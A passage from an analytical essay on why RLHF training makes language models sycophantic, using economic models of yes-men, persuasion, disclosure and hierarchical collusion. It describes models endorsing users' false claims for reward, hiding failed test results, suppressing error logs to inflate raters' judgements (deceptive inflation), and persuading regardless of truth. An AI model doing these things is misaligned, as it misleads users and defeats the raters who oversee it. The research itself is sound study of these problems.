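| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
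| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and models learn to flatter from them. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user deserved it.

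The bottom row matters more for sycophancy than the top one. ChatbotArena's users strongly favoured agreeable answers to mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured them. The bias therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to do, so the developer has some control over it.

### When training amplifies the tilt

Shapira and colleagues work out what such a bias does once training begins. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let $A$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the claim and 0 for one that corrects it. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by exactly

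$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

The covariance is positive, and agreement becomes more common, if the base policy's agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than its correcting answers. Otherwise agreement stays equally common or becomes rarer. The same holds for any other trait of an answer, such as its length.

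In the simplest case, rewards vary in the same way among agreeing and correcting responses, except that agreeing responses earn an extra Δ. This reward tilt is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses to the same mistaken prompt. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. A base agreement rate of 0.30 becomes 0.54 when βΔ is 1, and 0.76 when βΔ is 2. Because the effect depends only on the product βΔ, a slight preference for agreement under heavy optimisation can have the same effect as a strong preference under light optimisation.

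If $p$ is the base policy's rate of agreement, the covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the base policy almost always gives the correction. From a base rate of 1 per cent, agreement reaches 7 per cent at βΔ = 2, but 60 per cent at βΔ = 5. Shapira and colleagues' claim that such a base policy effectively eliminates the amplification therefore holds only when βΔ is small enough.

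**From comparisons to the tilt.** When β is small, the change in agreement is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$, so its direction depends only on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in averages the mean reward gap, and they trace it to mixed pairs, in which $y_1$ agrees with the user and $y_0$ corrects them. The mixed-pair bias is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

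$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the developer has unlimited comparisons, the mean reward gap equals $B$. For example, when agreeing answers win 60 per cent of the time in every mixed pair, both are 0.41.

Because $B$ averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is grovelling and wins 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of mixed pairs, but $B$ is −0.09, so the average reward favours correction. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement a little.

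Heavier training instead raises agreement, from a base rate of 30 per cent to 37 per cent at β = 1 and 75 per cent at β = 5, because it removes the grovelling answers and makes the tactful ones more common. A developer who checked only the average would miss this. Shapira and colleagues give a related warning, with a counterexample in which a few corrections with very high rewards reverse the trend as β grows.

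Raters' choices never fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their result that tolerates some error. If actual and predicted preference rates on mixed pairs all lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a mixed-pair bias above 0.22 guarantees a positive mean reward gap. A bias of 0.22 means that the favoured kind of answer wins about 56 per cent of the time in every mixed pair, which is roughly the size of the largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression. When Shapira and colleagues scored answers with public reward models, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts had a positive gap.

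### A tilt without biased raters

Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation amplifies a bias but doesn't create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward, and before that from the raters. Their proofs assume a reward model flexible enough to learn each prompt separately from unlimited data, whereas a real one has to generalise from a limited set of prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons but still teach the model a broader link between agreement and reward.

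An extreme case shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose users are right in 80 per cent of the comparisons, and raters then prefer the agreeing answer with log-odds of 1. When users are wrong, raters prefer the correction with the same log-odds. The agreeing answer would then win 64 per cent of all comparisons, so a reward model that could detect agreement but not whether the user was right would score agreement 0.57 higher than correction on every prompt. If the base policy endorses mistaken claims 20 per cent of the time, training on this reward at β = 2 would raise that to 44 per cent. Training with a reward model that had learned the raters' real preferences would lower it to 3 per cent.

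These raters made no systematic error, so replacing them with better judges would not help. One recommendation from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is to rebalance the data by the validity of users' claims. With equal numbers of right and wrong users, the crude reward model would give agreement no extra reward, but endorsements of mistaken claims would stay at 20 per cent. Reducing them to 3 per cent requires a reward model that can detect when the user is wrong.

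## The conformity view: agents report what the evaluator believes

A supervisor who wants only the truth can still have workers who tell her what she already thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces this to the need to get workers to exert effort. If the supervisor never learns the right answer, she can check a worker's report only against her own opinion, so a worker who can guess that opinion has a reason to slant the report towards it. Unlike the biased-rater view, this account doesn't assume that the supervisor prefers agreement.

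*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can work to get a noisy signal of it, and harder work reduces the noise. The boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever know more than these two estimates, she has to pay the employee according to how close the two are. This works well as long as the employee knows nothing about her estimate, because the best way to match it is then to look for the truth. It goes wrong when the employee can find out what she thinks.

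### What a hint does to a report

Suppose an engineer has to forecast how early or late a project will finish. The truth, measured in units of ten days, has mean zero and variance 1. The engineer's signal $S$ and the supervisor's opinion $B$ each equal the truth plus an independent error of variance 1. The engineer has also overheard a remark that hints at the supervisor's opinion. This hint, $H$, equals $B$ plus another error of variance 1. The truth and all the errors are normally distributed.

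As evidence about the truth, the hint contains both the supervisor's error and its own, so its precision is only 1/2. The engineer's signal and prior knowledge have a precision of 1 each. Dividing by the total of 2.5 gives the best estimate of the truth:

$$0.4\,S + 0.2\,H$$

The report that comes closest to the supervisor's opinion on average is the best prediction of $B$. Its weights $w_S$ and $w_H$ solve $2w_S + w_H = 1$ and $w_S + 3w_H = 2$, which gives

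$$0.2\,S + 0.6\,H$$

If the engineer's signal points to ten days late and the hint to ten days early, the honest forecast is two days late, but the forecast that best matches the supervisor's is four days early.

An honest forecast also gives the hint some weight. Kim and Ryu explain in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a sensible person may follow an instruction that contradicts their own evidence because the instruction carries information. Someone who agrees with the boss is therefore a yes-man only if they agree more than the evidence justifies. Similarly, *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy in language models, defines pandering as support for a factual claim that follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user justifies.

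The engineer's own work matters less as the hint gets better. The last column below shows how much the engineer's signal reduces the average squared distance between the report and the supervisor's opinion.

| What the engineer knows of the opinion | Best estimate of the truth | Report closest to the opinion | Gain from own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × signal | 0.5 × signal | 0.50 |
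| A hint with error variance 1 | 0.4 × signal + 0.2 × hint | 0.2 × signal + 0.6 × hint | 0.07 |
| The exact opinion | 0.33 × signal + 0.33 × opinion | The opinion itself | 0 |

Even a supervisor who understands all this can't recover the engineer's signal exactly. In the signal-jamming model, the evaluator knows how much influence to expect and subtracts it. Here the supervisor can subtract her own opinion from the report, but she doesn't know exactly what the engineer overheard, so the signal she recovers has an error variance of 10 instead of 1.

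If she relied only on her own opinion, her error variance would be 0.5. Combining it with the honest report would lower the variance to 0.36, while combining it with the shaded report lowers it only to 0.48, a sixth of the improvement. If she takes the shaded report at face value and acts on it alone, the error variance is 0.8, so she would have done better to ignore the engineer. The shaded report still looks better to her than the honest one because it is closer to her own opinion.

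### Effort against honesty

A flat wage gives the engineer no reason to distort the report, but also no reason to do research. A bonus for matching the supervisor's opinion gives the engineer a reason to do both. Once the hint is available, the supervisor would have to offer a bonus 7.5 times as large to keep the engineer's incentive to do research as strong as before.

A larger bonus also overrides whatever scruples the engineer has. Suppose the engineer loses $b$ for each squared unit of distance from the supervisor's opinion, and 1 for each squared unit of distance from the honest estimate. The best report is then

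$$\frac{\text{honest estimate} + b \times \text{matching report}}{1+b}$$

At $b = 1$, this is 0.3 × signal + 0.4 × hint. At $b = 7.5$, it is 0.22 × signal + 0.55 × hint, which is nearly full conformity.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts so that its workers stay honest. In his model, the inefficiency arises even if workers don't mind risk, whereas economists often explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk. The desire to conform is also likely to make decision-making more centralised, which makes sense if a supervisor learns little from her subordinates.

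*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) argues that the trade-off is avoidable because a well-designed contract gets the worker both to exert effort and to tell the truth. In the engineer's case, the supervisor could ask for the signal and the hint separately, combine them herself with the weights 0.2 and 0.6, and base pay on how close the result is to her opinion. The engineer then couldn't gain by misreporting either number. Some lies wouldn't change the engineer's pay, such as raising the signal by 3 and lowering the hint by 1, but a slight preference for honesty is enough to rule them out.

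The supervisor can then raise the bonus without making the engineer's report less honest. However, she has to know how noisy each source is, and the scheme fails when the engineer knows her exact opinion. The weight on the engineer's signal is then zero, so no bonus of this kind, however large, rewards research.

### When the prompt states the opinion

A user might tell a language model that their budget saves 12 per cent of their income, then rate its answer by how well it matches that belief. The model would get the highest rating by answering 12 per cent, even if it could work out that the true figure is 9 per cent.

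Overcoming Bias objects that the boss in the model ought to hide her opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men typically make their opinions clear. The post suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, likewise mention yes-men as one of the problems that arise when firms monitor supervisors' decisions directly. Chatbot users have a more ordinary reason to reveal their opinions, since they often can't ask their question without doing so.

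If raters tend to choose the answer closer to their own view, and the prompts reveal that view, a reward model given the prompts can learn to predict it. Training then moves the policy towards the predicted view. The conformity model can therefore apply even if the policy doesn't deliberately guess at anyone's opinion.

Take a user who thinks their essay deserves 8 out of 10. Suppose the base policy's marks follow a bell curve around 5 with a variance of 1, and the reward falls by half the squared distance from the user's mark. The optimal policy's average mark is

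$$\frac{5 + 8\beta}{1+\beta}$$

or 6.5 at β = 1 and 7.5 at β = 5. This is the engineer's formula again, with optimisation pressure in place of the bonus and the penalty for leaving the base policy in place of scruples.

Actual reward models don't seem to favour agreement so consistently. Shapira and colleagues added mistaken users to factual questions. The user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. Objections tilted the reward towards agreement slightly more often than suggestions did, but the average reward still favoured correction on most prompts. If the rewards had measured only closeness to the user's opinion, they would have favoured agreement on almost every prompt. The raters behind these models must have had another source of information or given the user's view limited weight.

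*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also reports a result that is hard to explain with a simple version of the conformity view. The rate of sycophantic agreement was 93 per cent when prompts had a casual framing, 5 per cent with a neutral framing and 2 per cent with an expert one. A policy that copied any opinion it found would not vary this much. The casual framing may suggest a different kind of evaluator, or it may resemble conversations in which people agree with each other.

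The model also assumes that nobody learns the truth later. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who compete for promotion by making investment decisions, and find that they become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Andrea Prat distinguishes information about an expert's action from information about its consequences, and argues that only information about the action can hurt the principal by encouraging conformism. Raters of chatbot answers mostly have information about the action, because they usually choose between answers before anyone has followed the advice.

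### Shared mistakes and kindness

A rater may prefer an agreeable answer because they share the user's false belief, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement, or because they think agreeing is kinder. Only self-agreement works as in Prendergast's model, where raters sincerely judge by their own opinion. Using better-informed raters would remove self-agreement, but those raters might still prefer agreeable answers out of kindness.

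We can tell the two apart by showing independent raters prompts from both sides of the same question. If the raters share a popular mistake, they will prefer agreement when the user makes that mistake and correction when the user takes the other side. Kind raters will prefer agreement in both cases. Shapira and colleagues point out that a preference for the user's stance can exist on both sides of a topic, so a dataset that covers both sides evenly can still teach a reward model that agreement is good.

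This test works only if the raters are not the people who wrote the prompts. Someone who sincerely makes a false claim in a prompt and then rates the answer will judge it by that claim, whichever side they are on. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that ratings by prompt writers produce more sycophancy than independent ratings.

Who does the rating could make a large difference. Suppose that raters who share a mistake choose the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time, and raters who know better choose it 27 per cent of the time. If three in ten independent raters share the mistake, agreement wins 41 per cent of comparisons, and training at β = 2 lowers the rate of agreement from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. If the people who made the claims do the rating, and all of them believe their own claims, the same training raises the rate to 65 per cent. But if everyone chose agreement 60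 per cent of the time out of kindness, the rate would rise to 36 per cent whoever did the rating.

Independent raters would help less when most people make the same mistake or when only the user knows the facts. If a user wrongly says that they save 12 per cent of their income, a rater will probably believe it and so share the mistake, unless the prompt includes the figures and the rater redoes the calculation.

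Shapira and colleagues' experiments use existing reward models and don't compare the two ways of collecting ratings. The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed don't settle the matter either. In both hh-rlhf and ChatbotArena, the people who rated the answers had written the prompts themselves, yet the preference for agreeable answers to mistaken moral claims was far stronger in ChatbotArena, so rating by prompt authors can't explain the difference.

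Even in a controlled comparison, raters who wrote the prompt may resent being corrected in a way that other raters don't. To separate resentment from belief, an experimenter could ask some raters to write prompts containing claims they know to be false, and give other raters prompts written by someone whose mistake they share. If only raters who hold the false belief prefer agreement, whether or not they wrote the prompt, then shared mistakes are the cause.

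### Flattery with no opinion to copy

Much of what people call sycophancy involves no factual claim. *Pander Score* sets praise and emotional validation aside as separate behaviours. The conformity view can explain some praise, since a user who shares a poem often reveals the verdict they hope for. It explains less well why a chatbot calls a plain question brilliant or tells an upset user that their feelings make perfect sense, because the user has stated no opinion on either matter.

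Workers also conform on matters unrelated to their work. In *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012) grouped one manager with three workers, who answered two quiz questions. Everyone had already rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. The workers learned the manager's rating of one of these and could then change their own. The manager, who earned a fixed wage, could look up the workers' scores and opinions for free before giving one worker double the pay of the others.

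When the manager decided pay, workers whose opinions differed from the manager's moved closer in 57 per cent of cases. They still did so in 32 per cent when pay was random, so slightly more than half of the cases of conformity would have happened anyway. Robin and colleagues conclude that most of the conformity was strategic, which is true of its average size but not of the number of cases. Leaving out those who moved away, workers closed 42 per cent of the gap when the manager decided pay and 19 per cent when it was random.

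The managers rewarded agreement, though less than in a version where workers couldn't change their opinions, so they seem to have partly discounted it. A manager like the one in Prendergast's model would have ignored a worker's taste in reggae, since she could see how many questions the worker had answered correctly. When Robin and colleagues tied the manager's pay to the workers' scores, managers gave performance more weight, but they still favoured workers who agreed with them, and workers adjusted their opinions as before.

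## The persuasion view: agents choose which evidence the rater sees

An engineer who knows the supervisor's opinion can repeat it, but often the supervisor has no firm opinion until she reads the report. Her verdict then depends on what the engineer included and left out. Raters are often in the same position. A language model's answer usually comes with reasons, and a rater with only a few minutes has little else to judge it by. On the persuasion view, those reasons are evidence selected to win approval, even when all of them are true.

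### How a careful rater comes to approve wrong answers

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether one person can persuade another who reasons perfectly and knows the first is trying to. In their example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the results honestly to a judge.

Their numbers work equally well for a rater. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's answers are right, and that a rater approves an answer if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely to be right. Without explanations, she rejects everything. If the explanations always revealed whether the answer was right, she would approve 30 per cent. Now suppose the model gives a convincing explanation with every right answer and also with a share $q$ of the wrong ones. A rater who knows this and sees a convincing explanation should believe that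 the answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\,q}$$

This is at least 50 per cent when $q$ is at most 3/7. At $q = 3/7$, she approves 60 per cent of all answers, including 43 per cent of the wrong ones.

The rater reasons correctly. She is 50 per cent confident in six answers out of ten and certain that the other four are wrong, so her average confidence is 30 per cent, which is correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct reasoning determines only this average. An answer she rejects adds nothing to the model's approval rate, whether she is 0 or 49 per cent confident in it. The disclosure that maximises approval therefore gives her no confidence in the answers she rejects and just enough confidence in the rest to approve them.

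With the explanations, the rater judges 70 per cent of answers correctly, the same share as if she rejected every answer unread. If she approved an answer only when she was at least 80 per cent confident it was right, the best $q$ would drop to 11 per cent. She would then judge 92.5 per cent of answers correctly and still approve every right answer. But a rater who thinks an answer is 60 per cent likely to be right would rather approve it, so she has trouble keeping to the stricter standard, much as a firm has trouble keeping a promise to ignore lobbying. A developer could write the standard into the raters' instructions.

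### Where persuasion pays most

The gain depends on how close the rater already is to approving. With a threshold of 50 per cent:

| Right answers | Approved without explanations | Approved under the best disclosure | Wrong answers approved under the best disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 0% | 60% | 43% |
| 45% | 0% | 90% | 82% |
| 49% | 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

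When fewer than 50 per cent of the model's answers are right, the best disclosure gets the rater to approve twice as many answers as are right, so disclosure gains the most approvals just below that threshold. Above it, disclosure gains nothing, because the rater approves everything anyway. She is no better protected there, since the model does best by revealing nothing when evidence that sometimes exposes a wrong answer can only lose approvals.

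This suggests two forms of sycophancy. A user who is confident that they save 12 per cent of their income starts above the threshold, and an answer keeps their approval by not questioning the figure. If the user is unsure, they start near the threshold, and a selective argument for the figure wins their approval. Arguing hard for what the user already firmly believes gains nothing in this model, so the model doesn't explain every kind of agreement.

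The result also depends on the verdict being all or nothing. If the rater instead reported her confidence and the developer used that number as the reward, the average reward would be 0.3 under every disclosure rule, provided that the rater knew the rule. The model would then gain nothing by selecting evidence.

### Does a trained policy count as a commitment?

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender chooses a disclosure rule in advance, the receiver sees the rule, and the sender can't hide or distort the result. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but they think it fits some real cases fairly well. For instance, American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals refuse to publish clinical trials that weren't registered before enrolling patients.

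A trained policy has the same form as a disclosure rule. A disclosure rule gives a probability distribution over messages for each state of the world, and a policy gives one over responses for each prompt. The policy's parameters don't change while it answers, so it can't abandon the rule after detecting that a particular answer is wrong. It does need some internal information about which answers are wrong, or its explanations would be equally convincing for right and wrong answers.

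The prosecutor makes a convincing case against only 3/7 of innocent defendants, because any more would make the judge doubt every convincing case. In training, however, a fixed reward model scores each response separately, so a convincing explanation earns the same reward no matter how many wrong answers have one. Suppose the base policy gives convincing explanations for all right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and that a convincing explanation earns 1 extra unit of reward. Training at β = 2 raises the share of wrong answers with convincing explanations from 20 to 65 per cent. Only 40 per cent of the convincingly explained answers are then right, and a rater who knew this would reject them all.

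Raters probably don't know it. Kamenica's (2019) review of the field describes receivers who understand how their information is produced. But a rater sees a handful of answers from a policy that changes between rounds, and she seldom learns which of the answers she approved were wrong. If she still assumes the old 20 per cent, she is 68 per cent confident in every convincing answer and approves 75 per cent of all answers.

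That is above 60 per cent, the highest approval rate possible when raters reason perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their sender gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game with the same rational receiver. A higher rate would therefore mean that raters have misjudged the policy, or that the threshold is lower than assumed.

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while accuracy barely did. Under the signal-jamming model, that pattern is evidence that raters don't discount, but under the persuasion model it can occur even when they discount perfectly. Asking raters how confident they are would help to separate the explanations, because the confidence of raters who know the policy equals, on average, the accuracy of the answers.

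### Evidence that raters can check

The prosecutor decides what to investigate, but in other cases the evidence already exists and the sender decides only whether to show it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who cannot lie but can withhold information.

Suppose a coding assistant tests each program it writes. The scores range from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the assistant can attach the test log or leave it out, but can't fake it. At first, the rater assumes a program with no log is average and gives it 50. Every program that scored above 50 then does better with its log attached. Once those logs are attached, the programs without one average only 25, so any program that scored above 25 also does better with its log. The average keeps halving, in a process economists call unravelling, until the rater assumes that a program with no log scored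 zero.

Strategic senders and receivers can work out every step at once, but training might need a round of fresh ratings for each one. The reward for a missing log falls only after raters learn what a missing log means and the developer refits the reward model. After three rounds, logs with scores below 12.5 would still be missing.

Company managers often keep quiet, even about earnings forecasts whose release wouldn't change the firm's earnings. Dye (1985) argues in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that they do so because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

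Suppose, then, that the coding assistant runs tests only with probability $p$, and the rater can't see whether it did. Let $x$ be the score she assigns to a program without a log. The programs without a log are those with no tests, which average 50, and those with scores below $x$, which average $x/2$. So

$$x = \frac{50\,(1-p) + \frac{px}{100}\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-p) + \frac{px}{100}}$$

If tests exist half the time, the cut-off $x$ is 41, and the assistant hides every score below that. The cut-off falls to 24 at $p$ = 90 per cent and to 9 at 99 per cent, so even a 1 per cent chance that there was nothing to show lets the assistant hide its worst results. An honest assistant that ran no tests then gets less than the 50 its program deserves.

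A developer can restore unravelling for code by running tests on every program and telling raters that it does so. Most other prompts have no comparable set of tests. A rater reading an answer about a medical symptom or a business plan doesn't know which relevant facts the model could have mentioned, so bad news can stay hidden.

### Claims that cost nothing

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk, in which the sender can send any message, true or false, without a direct penalty. A model's assurance that it has double-checked every step is cheap talk unless the user can see the checks. If such assurances raise the reward, training adds them to right and wrong answers alike, and they stop carrying information about whether an answer is right.

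Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Suppose an adviser reports on a draft whose quality may lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and wants the reader to think it is 10 points better than it is. The reader can't trust an exact mark, because the adviser would inflate it. But the adviser can credibly call drafts below 30 "weak" and the rest "good", which the reader takes to mean 15 and 65 on average. For a draft worth exactly 30, the adviser wants the reader to think 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either word. If the adviser wants to add 25 points or more, no message about the draft's quality is credible. A policy trained purely for approval is like an adviser who always wants the highest mark, so a rater who understood this would learn nothing from its assurances.

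Most answers mix assurances with facts that somebody could check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this mix with a game called MixTalk. One language model, the sender, is given several private facts, for example about a used car, and writes a message about them. A second model can check some of the claims within a budget, with each check lowering its payoff, and then estimates all the facts. Each explicit claim lowers the sender's payoff, and there is a further penalty if a reliable check contradicts the claim.

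Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments among five models in settings based on recruitment, insurance claims and used-car listings. The senders switched between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out, depending on what the receiver could verify. Models that were good senders were often poor receivers, so developers who replace human raters with a model can't assume that one skilled at persuading will resist persuasion. Receivers became more robust when their prompts included a summary of successful play from earlier games.

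### Hidden errors and needless proof

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) applies the problem of hidden evidence to RLHF. In the paper's model, the rater sees only part of what an agent does, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. The developer then fits a reward model as if the rater had seen everything. Training therefore maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the rater on average, rather than how good it is.

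Lang and colleagues define two ways this goes wrong, both relative to the policy with the highest true value. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if raters overestimate it more on average and it looks better to them. It shows **overjustification** if raters underestimate it less on average but its true value is lower. Neither definition refers to intent. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire hour-long meeting showing an adviser that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

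In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that uses them. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure brings the total to −5 because the user dislikes not being told. If the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped CUDA or hid a failure.

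The table compares two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5. In the second, it installs successfully 10 per cent of the time and the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9.

| What the agent does | True value, likely success | Apparent value, trusting rater | True value, unlikely success | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
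|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Skips CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |

The trusting rater values a silent log at −2, the average of a harmless skip (1) and a hidden failure (−5), and an honest error message at −4. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5, so training selects it, although it is really worth only 3. This is called deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better only if the rater thought the probability that a silent log hid a failure was above 5/6.

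A rater's suspicion can also harm the user. When installing CUDA will probably fail, the agent should skip it, but a suspicious rater interprets the skip as a cover-up. Training therefore selects for attempting the installation with errors visible, because this proves that the agent is hiding nothing. This behavior is called overjustification, and it leaves the user 3.5 points worse off.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to fail, provided that each state of the world always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. If training selects a policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, this difference must be larger for the selected policy. So raters either overestimate it more than they do the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or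 underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

A silent log resembles Dye's silent manager, except that Dye's investors interpret silence correctly on average, while Lang and colleagues' rater has a fixed belief that need not match the policy. After training in the first situation, the agent never skips CUDA, so every silent log conceals a failure, but the rater still assumes half the time that nothing failed. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew the policy and reasoned correctly would make no error on average. That rater would value hiding errors at exactly 3, and honest logging would score higher.

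Their deception thus comes entirely from the rater's ignorance of the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's rater knows the policy but still approves wrong answers because she gives yes-or-no verdicts. Telling raters how a policy behaves would fix the first problem but not the second.

A developer who can't inform the raters could try to correct for what they don't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training selected a suboptimal policy in all four cases, while training that accounted for the raters' limited view found the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth, which had the trusting rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can't tell from the ratings whether the user minds the suppression. With real raters, the developer would also have to estimate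 what they believe, which is much harder.

### Training language models to persuade

Those examples have a few states and a few actions. Experiments with language models test whether training produces persuasive strategies in ordinary prose. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one model, the sender, argue for claims taken from debate websites and similar sources. A second model, the receiver, gave its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender's score was the change in that position, regardless of whether the claim was true.

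On 475 test cases with the small model Llama-3.1-8B as receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. All of these models are now old. The larger gains over three rounds suggest that a sender can choose evidence better after seeing the receiver's reaction, though a receiver that gives way under repetition would produce the same results.

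Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 cases, keeping the receiver fixed, like a reward model. The table shows the average gain before and after training with one of the two algorithms they tried. The other gave broadly similar results.

| Receiver | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the receiver in training) | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
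| Mistral-7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

The improvement carried over to receivers not used in the sender's training, so the sender had learned more than one model's quirks. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. Mistral moved by more than a point after one message from the untrained sender, while Llama hardly moved.

Gains this large are hard to reconcile with the theory behind the experiment. If a receiver reasons perfectly, knows how the sender selects evidence, and reports the whole number nearest to its expected position, persuasion can exploit only the rounding, which adds less than one point. Average gains of 1.2 to 1.7 mean that the receivers either failed to discount the sender's selection or started out with too little support for the claims. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are imperfect stand-ins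 for rational receivers. They had 45 people review 149 conversations, and report that the receiver's changes of position were mostly reasonable in direction and size, but a receiver can move in a reasonable direction and still discount too little.

They also checked whether gains peaked at intermediate beliefs, as predicted. Gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium to high confidence in the claim. This fits the prediction that a hostile receiver is hard to persuade, but fits less well with the prediction that there is little to gain when the receiver already favours the claim.

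Models without such training don't always handle information well. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) describes language models failing at a board game where players must hide a secret from one opponent while hinting at it to their allies. The effect of training also depends on who the receivers are. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares senders trained against a receiver instructed to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule with senders trained against a mixture of receivers, most of which depart from the rule in different ways. Senders trained on the mixture were more persuasive against almost every type of receiver, and all three small models trained this way outperformed GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model without this training. Pools of human raters are also mixtures, so a developer who recruits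 more varied raters to avoid one group's bias may also be training the model to persuade more kinds of people.

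## The three-tier view: paid raters have incentives of their own

Most people who rate language models for a living work for a contractor that times them and decides whether to pay them. That makes a rater an agent as well as a supervisor. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied three-tier organisations, in which a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent, and the supervisor and the agent may team up against the principal. Tirole warns that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and communication within the hierarchy.

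### What an honest report costs

The supervisor in Tirole's model sometimes finds proof of how productive the agent is, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. Suppose a job costs a worker either $60 or $100, with equal probability, and only the worker knows which. Without proof, the firm has to offer $100 to be sure of getting the job done. When the cost is $60, the supervisor finds proof half the time, and the firm can offer $60 if the supervisor reports it. The worker gains $40 if the supervisor hides the proof, so would pay the supervisor up to that much to hide it.

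The firm can prevent this by paying the supervisor $40 for the proof. In general, the reward for a damaging report must match the worker's loss from it, minus any value lost in the side deal. If a favour that costs the worker $40 is worth only $20 to the supervisor, a reward of $20 is enough. Tirole shows that the firm loses nothing by setting pay so that no side deal is worthwhile.

A $40 reward gives the supervisor everything the firm saves on the worker, but the firm may still gain by paying the supervisor a lower salary. The supervisor collects the reward a quarter of the time, or $10 on average, and might accept a salary that is $10 lower. A supervisor who dislikes risk, as Tirole's does, wants extra money for accepting uncertain pay, and that extra is the firm's net cost of keeping the supervisor honest.

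Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a second kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. They find that the principal can ignore this possibility if monitoring is cheap and likely to uncover something.

### A favour without a deal

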